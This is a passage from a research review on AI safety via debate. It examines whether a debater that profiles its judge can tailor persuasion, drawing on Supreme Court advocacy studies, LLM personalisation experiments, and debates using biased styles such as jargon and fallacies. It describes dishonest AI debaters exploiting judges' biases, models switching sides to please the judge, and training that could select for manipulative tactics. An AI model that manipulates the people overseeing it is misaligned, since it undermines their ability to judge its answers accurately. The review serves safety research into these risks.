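The model was least certain about Kennedy and Chief Justice John Roberts, and it was wrong about both. Kennedy voted against the law. Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold most of it, but he rejected the interstate commerce argument and upheld the mandate as a tax. An author who followed the formula would have spent four-fifths of the brief on the commerce argument, which did not convince Roberts. The calculation could not have recommended the tax argument because it compared only two topics. One case is poor evidence about the model's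 general accuracy, but it shows how incomplete information about a judge can mislead an advocate.

In another analysis, Sim and colleagues measured how much the amicus briefs helped the model explain each justice's votes. The briefs helped most with John Paul Stevens and Clarence Thomas, and least with Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor, two swing justices whom lawyers presumably tried hardest to win over. Perhaps both sides wrote for those two and their efforts cancelled out, though the measure is noisy. Sim and colleagues caution against drawing causal conclusions from the ranking. They describe the model as a tool for analysis and for generating hypotheses, and do not claim to have shown that a tailored brief changes votes.

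### Aiming at the swing justice

Another way to detect tailoring is to count how often a brief cites a particular justice's opinions. Political scientists did this with more than 26,000 briefs that parties and outside groups filed at the Supreme Court between 1984 and 2015. Lawyers with more experience there more often cited the median justice, the one in the ideological middle of the Court. The side that cited that justice more was more likely to win, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the lawyers' experience and the number of briefs.

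This is the most direct evidence that targeting a swing justice works, but it has another plausible explanation. If Kennedy has written three opinions protecting a certain kind of speech, lawyers defending a speaker will cite him often and the government's lawyers will not. Kennedy would probably vote for the speaker even without those citations. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how well each side's position already matched the justice's past opinions before anyone wrote a brief.

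Lawyers can also tailor citations to a group of justices rather than to one. According to SCOTUSblog, briefs from the Solicitor General's office cited Antonin Scalia on 80 pages, more than any other justice, compared with 70 for Elena Kagan and 61 for Clarence Thomas. Scalia died in 2016, so recent citations can't be meant to win his vote, but they may be meant to appeal to the current majority, which shares his preference for deciding cases by the exact wording of a law.

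In *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?*, Feldman (2026) split 44 briefs about the president's power to impose tariffs into segments and compared their words and phrases with a profile of each justice's typical language. The analysis measures which justice a brief resembles, and Feldman does not claim that the resemblance wins votes. The resemblance may not be deliberate, since any brief about the wording of a law will sound like a justice who writes mostly about the wording of laws.

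Swing justices may also be hard to persuade when their vote decides the case. Research by Tom Clark, Pablo Montagnes and Jörg Spenkuch, described in Kellogg Insight's *Supreme Court Justices Become Less Impartial and More Ideological* (2018), suggests that justices vote more ideologically in those cases. McAtee and McGuire (2007) found that lawyers' advocacy had no measurable effect in the most prominent cases and more effect in obscure ones. If both are right, a tailored legal argument is most likely to work in an obscure, technical dispute where the justice has no firm opinion. Many questions for AI debate would be similar, since judges need the debate when the subject is unfamiliar to them.

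### Lawyers who once worked for the justice

Some lawyers know a justice's habits from having worked in the justice's office. Each justice employs several law clerks, usually for a year, to summarise cases and help draft opinions. Law firms compete to hire former clerks, and by 2018 were paying signing bonuses of $400,000.

Black and Owens (2021), in *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court*, analysed 40 years of votes to see whether former clerks are more likely to win the vote of the justice they clerked for. A former clerk was 16% more likely to win that justice's vote than an otherwise similar lawyer who had never clerked at the Court. The advantage over a lawyer who had clerked for a different justice was about the same, at 14 to 16%. Former clerks had no significant advantage with the other justices.

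Tailoring explains this pattern better than general skill does, because a lawyer who was simply better at arguing should do better with all nine justices. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Law Firms Pay Supreme Court Clerks $400,000 Bonuses. What Are They Buying?*, Owens attributes the advantage to the clerks' close knowledge of how their justice thinks.

However, former clerks may do better for reasons other than knowing how the justice thinks. The justice may like and trust them, and may have hired them partly because they already agreed about the law. Clients might also hire a justice's former clerk mainly for cases that the justice is likely to favour. An AI debater that had learned a judge's habits would not have that friendship, so it might gain less than a former clerk does.

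In a later analysis of the 1993 to 2014 terms, which adjusted for lawyers' education and experience, former clerks were about 10 to 12% more likely to win the vote of the justice they had worked for, but also about 5% more likely to win the votes of other justices. Some of their advantage therefore seems to come from general skill or reputation. The larger advantage with their own justice is the best evidence from the courts that knowing an individual judge helps an advocate. It is only a correlation, though, and neither analysis can show whether the extra votes were mistaken.

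### Style and readability

Most research on the wording of briefs is about what works on judges in general. Black, Hall and colleagues studied 1,677 cases, according to their summary for SCOTUSblog, and found that parties whose briefs contained less emotional language were more likely to win a justice's vote. They think justices take emotional language as a sign that the writer isn't credible.

The evidence on readability is mixed. One study of appeals found no connection between a brief's readability and whether it won. In trial courts, more readable briefs did better when a party asked the judge to decide a case without a trial. *Does Lawyering Matter?* also looked at such requests and found that the best predictor of success was which earlier cases a brief cited. Briefs that cited the same cases as other winning briefs tended to succeed. That may reflect good legal research, or a strong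 case with many helpful precedents.

If these features do influence judges, an advocate could use them without knowing who the judge is. One result comes closer to tailoring. Male justices seemed to penalise male lawyers for emotional language and reward female lawyers for it, while female justices showed no such pattern. A lawyer could use this to adjust a brief for male justices as a group, but it doesn't show what would persuade one of them and not another.

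### Experiments on sitting judges

Experiments can show causes more clearly than court records can, because researchers randomly assign what each judge reads. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave written problems to 167 federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). In one problem, the judges decided how much compensation to award a badly injured person. Some first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request clearly had no merit, but it introduced a low number. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who never saw the request.

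A defendant's lawyer could exploit this by making a hopeless request just to mention the number. The study tested judges for five common errors of judgement. They were as prone as other people to three, including this one, and less prone to the other two, so legal experience seems to protect against only some errors.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn used a more realistic task for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 32 US federal judges briefs, other legal materials, and 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a case from an international tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied which side a weak precedent favored and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The defendant's character had a large effect on the decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

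In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. Someone who studied only these explanations would have learned little about what changed the verdicts. A lawyer who cites a judge's own opinions may therefore be appealing to reasons the judge likes to give, which don't always decide the case. Training an AI debater on verdicts avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the judge's explanations.

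Neither experiment tested tailoring, because the researchers chose influences that they expected to work on judges in general. The results show that experienced judges are susceptible to irrelevant information, which makes general manipulation possible. To test tailoring, researchers would need to identify each judge's weaknesses, then randomly give some judges an argument matched to their own weaknesses and others an argument matched to someone else's. No such experiment on sitting judges appears to exist.

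### Software that profiles judges

Lawyers can now buy profiles of individual judges. Lex Machina, a service owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, reports, for example, how often a judge grants a particular kind of request. Another LexisNexis product, Context, launched in 2018, searches a judge's opinions for the cases and wording that the judge relies on most. Lawyers have always studied judges by reading their old opinions, and these services make that quicker. No published trial appears to have compared lawyers who had such a profile with similar lawyers who did not.

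A profile can also look more precise than it is. If a judge has granted 12 of 20 requests of one kind, the recorded rate is 60%, but the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The requests also differed in strength, so the recorded rate may depend more on the cases than on the judge.

France restricted this kind of profiling in March 2019. Article 33 of a law reforming the justice system forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The article was also part of an effort to put more court decisions online, which would have made profiling much easier. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or let people choose the court most likely to favour them. These concerns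 extend beyond tailored arguments, and lawyers can still read a judge's decisions and remember what worked.

### How courts differ from AI debate

Supreme Court justices leave a public record of votes and signed opinions, while most people who might judge AI debates have published nothing about how they make decisions, so tailoring is easier in court at first. Training an AI debater on one judge's verdicts can reverse that advantage. The cases in Sim and colleagues' study numbered about 90 a year. At half an hour per debate, one person could give an AI debater 90 verdicts in little more than a working week.

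Lawyers also get few chances to experiment. Few lawyers argue 100 cases before the Supreme Court, and none can argue the same case twice to see which version works better. An AI debater in training can try many versions of an argument on similar questions. This makes AI debate more dangerous than the court evidence suggests, especially if an AI imitation of the judge gives most of the verdicts.

In court, both sides can study the same justices. If they tailor their arguments equally well, their efforts may cancel out, and researchers would then see little effect even if tailoring is powerful. The former clerks may show a clearer advantage because often only one side has a lawyer who worked for that justice. Two copies of one AI model would also be evenly matched, except where the judge already leans towards one answer.

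Justices can discuss cases with their clerks. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2017), in *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary*, found that clerks influence how justices vote, seemingly by persuading them, especially in prominent cases and when the justices are closely divided. A clerk might notice that a brief is appealing to the justice's sympathies, although lawyers can tailor their arguments to clerks too. Someone judging an AI debate alone is probably more exposed to tailored persuasion, unless developers provide an assistant or a jury.

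Lawyers who lie to a court risk fines, the loss of their licence and the distrust of judges they will meet again. An AI debater has no career to protect, so developers would have to build penalties into its training, and they could only penalise tactics that they or the judge noticed. This difference also makes AI debate riskier, at least for outright lies. It matters less for choosing which true points to emphasise, because lawyers are allowed to do that, and it is much of what they do when they write for a particular judge.

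Finally, AI debate is mainly for questions that have a correct answer, which many Supreme Court cases don't. Having a correct answer should help the honest debater, as long as the judge can check the evidence. When researchers know the answer, they can also measure the harm from tailoring.

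## Does knowing a person make AI more persuasive to them?

To test whether knowing a person makes AI more persuasive to them, researchers give a language model information about some participants but not others, then compare how far each group's opinions move. If they assign participants to the groups at random, the difference shows the effect of the information. Some experiments found large gains from personalisation, but the largest experiment found a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

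### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

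Salvi and colleagues emphasise the comparison between GPT-4 with the profile and a human opponent without one. Participants who faced GPT-4 with the profile had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). For example, if 30% of people agreed with a human opponent after the debate, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that to about 44%. Salvi and colleagues also report that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the profile was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same result expressed as a probability, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) is 0.644.

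Neither figure measures the effect of the profile alone, because GPT-4 differs from a human opponent in many other ways. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, and humans who had the profile did 15.7% worse than humans who didn't, but chance could explain either difference.

Comparing GPT-4 with the profile to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the gain from the profile at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The original article had reported this gain as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. With only 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the experiment was too small to show whether the profile helped a great deal or not at all.

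GPT-4's writing looked much the same with and without the profile on measures such as tone, length and readability. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, someone checking debate transcripts for signs of tailoring would probably learn little from their style.

### Larger experiments on political opinions

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested a simpler kind of personalisation, in which GPT-4 wrote one message of about 200 words for each reader. The 8,587 participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. Some then read a message based on one to nine of these facts. Others read a general message, a message based on incorrect details about them, or no message. The messages dealt with four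 political issues, including sanctions on China and support for NATO.

Compared with reading nothing, general messages raised support for a position by an average of 6.20 percentage points and accurately targeted messages by 4.83. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226), but there was no sign that targeting helped. On China, the general message was clearly more persuasive, at 11.94 points against 7.29. Using more facts to target the messages made no detectable difference.

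GPT-4 did seem to make some use of the facts. On NATO, messages based on the right profile raised support by 5.62 points and those based on a wrong profile by only 0.96, but the general message raised it more than either, by 8.37. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, for instance by writing to every Democrat as if they held typical Democratic views. Another possibility is that the best arguments for a policy are those that appeal to most people. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result does not show that AI cannot personalise messages effectively, since they had tested only one model and one style of prompt.

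A single message also can't respond to the reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, therefore tested personalisation in conversations lasting seven turns on average. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, and tried three methods of personalisation:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
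- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with those details and nine others, such as age, party and confidence in the opinion.
- They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a particular person's mind, then had it choose the best of 12 or 20 drafts at each turn.

Personalisation made AI slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The sample was large enough to detect an effect this small, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect more, from 8.34 points to 10.60. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so the average gain from personalisation was about the same as that associated with one or two more claims.

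Two American studies also found little benefit. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared targeted messages and interactive conversations with one generic message, and found neither clearly more persuasive than the generic one. Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points whichever version they received, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

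Personalisation can look effective in studies that have no comparison group without it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots drew on participants' stated political preferences. An analysis done afterwards ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received no personalised answers, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the personalised group. In the earlier experiments, conversations with more personalisation may have been more persuasive for some other reason, such as the participant being more willing to talk.

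### Choosing stocks and planning for floods

Two experiments from 2026 moved away from political opinions, and they reached opposite results.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The experimenters assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking. For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographics and values. Separately, for half of all participants, it matched its manner of speaking to their personality. Tailoring did not change the evidence or the recommendation.

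Framing the arguments around the person raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the person's personality had no reliable effect.

A person's circumstances can be a good reason to prefer one investment to another, so some of this may have been useful advice. But the AI would have used the same facts to argue for whichever ranking it had been given. A dishonest debater could likewise find something in the judge's life that seems to support the wrong answer.

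The participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also cites experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Asking judges how much they trust a debater is therefore a poor way to detect tailored persuasion. An exploratory analysis in the stock experiment also suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to persuade, which is a concern for AI debate because its judges often lack expertise in the subject.

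Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people a fictional scenario in which experts recommended a risk budget for a city's flood barriers. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Everyone received the same counterarguments, but for some people the assistant explained them with terms and analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. The assistant's tone also varied: it was either warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral.

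The neutral assistant that didn't mention the person's background was the most persuasive, measured by how much people's confidence in the experts shifted. Personal analogies and warmth each made it less persuasive, and using both did no better than using neither. In every version, most people who had initially approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

The two experiments used different kinds of personal information. Someone's values can affect which stock suits them, but being a keen gardener doesn't affect whether a city needs a flood budget. A gardening analogy might make the argument easier to follow, but it doesn't give the gardener another reason to accept it. Openly mentioning the person's background may also have seemed contrived.

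### Why the results differ

The table shows the effect of personalisation in the experiments that compared the same AI with and without it.

| Experiment | What the AI used | Format | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Timed debate | Odds of greater agreement up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal facts | One message | 1.37 points lower, not significant |
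| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, often with other facts | Conversation | 0.43 points higher |
| Rahman, Cowan and Desai | Demographics and values | Conversation | Reconsideration up from 35.0% to 59.2% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | Conversation | Less persuasive with a neutral tone |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The interval for GPT-4's gain in the timed debates is wide enough to include a very small benefit, so that result is consistent with the large British experiment. The stock experiment's result is harder to attribute to chance, because its interval excludes zero.

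Conversations produced both the largest gain and a loss, so the format does not explain the pattern. In the British experiment, conversation made AI more persuasive than a single written message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Conversation also makes personalisation harder to measure, because a model without a profile can still pick up information about the person from their replies. If someone says they oppose a tax because their business is struggling, the model can respond to that without a form listing their occupation. The experiments measure what a profile adds to the information in those replies, which may be much less than the total gain from knowing the person.

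Topic seems to matter more. In the timed debates, GPT-4 with the profile had a clear advantage over humans on subjects where people tend to have weak or moderate opinions. On subjects that provoke strong ones, its odds were still 64.2% higher, but the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.14). Splitting the sample by topic left few debates in each group, so this is weak evidence that strong opinions resist personalisation.

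Research on advertising is more favourable to personalisation. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally worked better than generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones. Consumer choices depend on taste, so a message that fits the customer may well contain a better reason to buy. A judge's taste should matter much less when the question is whether a factual claim is true.

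Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that people rated political advertisements matched to their personality as more persuasive than mismatched ones. But a mismatched message can be worse than a general one, as Hackenburg and Margetts found. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. A debater who guesses wrongly about an anonymous judge could therefore do worse than one who doesn't guess.

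Pooling the AI experiments has not settled whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

Other experiments did not isolate the effect of personalisation. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, which in some debates was given information about their demographics and personality. The most effective version changed people's opinions 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a written argument by a human. But that version combined personalisation with invented statistics and a live debate, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point difference came from personalisation.

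### Debaters that choose the judge's side

In all these experiments, researchers decided which position the AI would defend. A debater that can choose its own position can also please the judge by defending what the judge already believes. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models often did this when given a description of the judge.

The researchers first checked which side of each question the four models already favoured. They asked each model all 300 questions five times, then again in different words, and kept only the 145 on which all four models were consistent. They then wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with a model's view. One model put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, for example, so its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

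A debater may be less persuasive when it argues for the judge's side instead of its own. In both debate and consultancy, the models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally favoured. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those for the side the debater had not favoured as better, especially in clarity and relevance. So a polished argument doesn't show that the debater would have given the same answer to a different judge.

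The judge, a language model, never played the vindictive character, so the experiment could not show whether switching sides helped. The questions also had no correct answers, so switching sides could not count as moving away from the truth.

In the original version of AI debate, debaters choose their own answers. If both chose the answer the judge already preferred, they would agree and the judge would hear no objection to it. Assigning them opposite answers prevents that, although each debater can still choose arguments to suit the judge.

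### A judge who hears both sides

Most of these experiments measured how far people's views shifted, not whether they became more accurate. Rahman, Cowan and Desai deliberately chose stocks that reasonable people could rank differently, and the political experiments asked about policies people disagree about. In an AI debate, greater persuasiveness makes verdicts worse only if it helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

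Personalised persuasion can also weaken false beliefs. Rahman, Cowan and Desai cite research in which conversations tailored to people who believed a conspiracy theory reduced their belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. The 20% is the effect of the whole conversation, so we can't tell from it how much the tailoring contributed.

The profiles also contained little information. A judge's age and party are poor predictors of whether that person misreads statistics or trusts confident experts too readily, which is what a dishonest debater would most like to know. Hackenburg and colleagues went further by giving models each person's opinion and the reasons for it. The gain was still below one point, so sparse profiles are less likely to be the whole explanation for the small effects. But their models had no record of which arguments had worked on the same person before, which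 a debater trained on one judge's verdicts could learn.

The people in these experiments also had a different task from a debate judge. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued against the position GPT-4 was defending. In every condition except GPT-4 with the profile, their opinions tended to harden towards the side they had been assigned. A judge in an AI debate has no side to defend and may be easier to persuade.

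On the other hand, a debate judge has a second AI to point out weaknesses in the first one's arguments, while the participants who discussed stocks or politics had to find such weaknesses themselves. None of the personalisation experiments with people included a second, opposing AI. The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues gave two opposing AIs a profile of the judge, but the judges in that test were language models.

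A shift in opinion also has to be large enough to change a verdict. Suppose judges' confidence in the correct answer after a debate is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each judge chooses the answer they find more likely. If personalisation moves every judge 0.43 percentage points towards the wrong answer, it changes the verdicts only of judges who would otherwise have been between 50% and 50.43% confident, or about one in 230. It would change more verdicts if many judges finished close to 50%, as they might on subjects they barely understand.

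## Do manipulative arguments win when an opponent can reply?

The personalisation experiments had no opposing debater, who might have made the manipulation useless by giving the judge reasons to ignore it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who each judged one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a common bias. Judges chose that side more often even though its opponent could argue back, but the opponent never commented on the style.

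### Debates about detective stories

Each story had a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had wrongly blamed. The judges saw only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to accuse a suspect, then to rebut the other side. Debaters could interpret the evidence in their own favour but could not invent any.

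In "The Diamond Necklace", for example, a necklace disappears during a party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wore the kind of high heels that leave deep marks in a carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, had pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

Liu and colleagues tested four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to facts from its opening, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first.
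- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words than it needs and adds an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add no substance.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the other side or pretending there are only two possibilities.

The researchers generated one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in each style, producing 64 manipulated debates. The side accusing the real culprit used each style as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the advantage of being right.

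### How far the verdicts moved

The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Debater A, who always spoke first, was chosen by 66.9% of judges when A used one of the styles and by 49.7% when B did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that difference.

Among the 72 people who judged ordinary debates, 70.8% chose A, slightly more than when A used a manipulative style. The difference may be chance, since the margin of error for a group that small is about ten points either way. The evidence for the effect therefore comes mainly from comparing manipulated debates with one another.

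In ordinary debates, judges were right 51% of the time, little better than guessing. The published figures imply that they were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a manipulative style and 43% of the time, worse than guessing, when the false side did, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of debate.

No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people judged each style. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret, because the extra reason in the verbose arguments may have persuaded some judges on its merits.

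### What the judges noticed

Only 30% of the people who judged manipulated debates could say which side was using a manipulative style, and 11% could name the style. About 49% reported noticing bias in the ordinary debates, which had none, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%). Noticing the style may have made them sceptical, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate about the culprit than the others, and those who said they were familiar with the style were just as likely to choose the side that used it.

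Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time in these debates, but confident judges were usually right in the debates about unfamiliar technologies. Giving confident judges more weight could therefore help in some debates and do harm in others.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker, but the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. The gap may therefore have come from differences in how hard the stories were to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

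### What the opponent did not do

When one side switched to jargon, the other side's words stayed the same as in the ordinary debate. The opponent disputed the accusation but never pointed out that the technical terms added nothing, which a debater trained to win would have good reason to do. The experiment shows that ordinary rebuttal did not fully protect judges, but it did not test whether a direct objection to the manipulation would have.

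The experiment also had no group that heard only one side, so it can't show how much protection the opponent gave. Without an opponent, the styles might have moved verdicts by much more than 8.6 points, or by the same amount.

An honest debater might do better to keep directing the judge to physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, than to complain about the opponent's style. Judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and several of those 16 had focused on the Colonel's pockets. However, the pattern did not hold in every story, and nobody randomly assigned judges to concentrate on physical evidence.

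Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each one, and a manipulated debate passed only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Debates that failed were rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore reflect jargon and long-windedness selected for swaying AI models, not typical examples of either. However, training would also reinforce the tactics that win debates, and if people were the judges, it could select for tactics that work on people.

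Finally, several people judged the same text, so the result concerns general manipulation rather than arguments tailored to individual judges. A debater who knew that one judge admired technical language and another distrusted it could choose a style for each, but experiments on personalised persuasion have produced conflicting results about how much such knowledge helps.

### Stronger advocates before AI judges

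A skilled advocate may sway a judge without deliberate tricks. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an advocate's skill matters when an AI decides a legal case. The study used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one court judge had dissented in each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could defend either side.

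Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 AI judges the facts of a case and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. Some of the judges were the same model with more or less time to reason. Advocates were assigned to parties at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the case had mattered.

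The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

Some of this advantage came from legal substance, which ought to influence a judge. In eight further comparisons, a model that had seen the arguments from the real case argued against a copy that had not. The informed model won more often in all eight, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Because the appeals had no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis could not tell whether stronger advocates led judges to worse decisions. Their advocates also had no chance to rebut each other.

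A judge that responds little to advocates' skill may still be a poor one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning responded least on average, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It also gave up its initial view in 82% of trials where it saw only an argument against that view. It seems to have been poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so it was close to guessing when it saw two opposing arguments.

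The Irish Times article *AI 'judges' can be 'very persuadable', study finds* reports the researchers' warning that people with more powerful AI advocates would have a systematic advantage in court. A debate between two copies of the same model avoids that imbalance in skill.

### Why AI judges are only indirect evidence about people

AI judges and people don't always find the same arguments persuasive. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The two graduates disagreed with each other on 80 of 180 pairs, so the choices of just two people are weak evidence of what other experts would prefer.

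The same set of debates can help people and mislead a model. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate. When AI judges read debates from that set without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models started with far more correct answers than the people did, so they had fewer errors for a debate to correct and more correct answers for it to overturn.

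Speaking order may also affect people and models differently. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, an AI judge favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. In the four ordinary detective debates, people were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. On the same debates, the six screening models did better when the true side spoke second, with 8 of 12 verdicts right, compared with 5 of 12 when it spoke first. These samples are tiny, but they give some reason not to assume that a story that is hard for people is also hard for models.

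Some weaknesses may affect only AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to reason at length, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when Suttle and Lillis gave it only the argument against its earlier view. When the same kind of argument was presented as a user's reply to its earlier decision, it changed its verdict in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that makes models too ready to agree with users. People also give in to social pressure, but there is no reason to expect them to do so at the same rates.

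Extra rebuttals helped AI judges in one study but not in another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that on code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one more turn of rebuttal almost made up for using a weaker judge. Neither result shows how much another reply would help a human judge.

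People and models share some weaknesses. The detective debates had all passed a test on AI judges, and they moved people in the same direction as the AI judges. But Liu and colleagues showed people only debates that had passed the test, so we can't tell from their experiment how well a model's reaction predicts a person's.

### An illustration of one-sided and two-sided tailoring

A simple model with invented numbers shows when tailoring would make a judge less accurate. It uses the log-odds that the judge chooses the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing it. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and positive log-odds mean the judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

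Suppose the evidence favours the truth by 0.8. Let T be the amount that tailoring adds to the true side's case and F the amount it adds to the false side's. The judge's chance of being right is then

σ(0.8 + T − F)

where σ is again the logistic function.

| Who tailors the argument | T | F | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 69% |
| False side only | 0 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Both, with equal benefit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |
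| Both, with more benefit to the false side | 0.5 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Both, with more benefit to the true side | 0.9 | 0.5 | 77% |

As with the Elo ratings, accuracy depends only on the difference between the two sides, so even weak tailoring could lower it if only the false side benefited. In this example, the judge would be wrong more often than right once the false side's advantage from tailoring exceeded 0.8.

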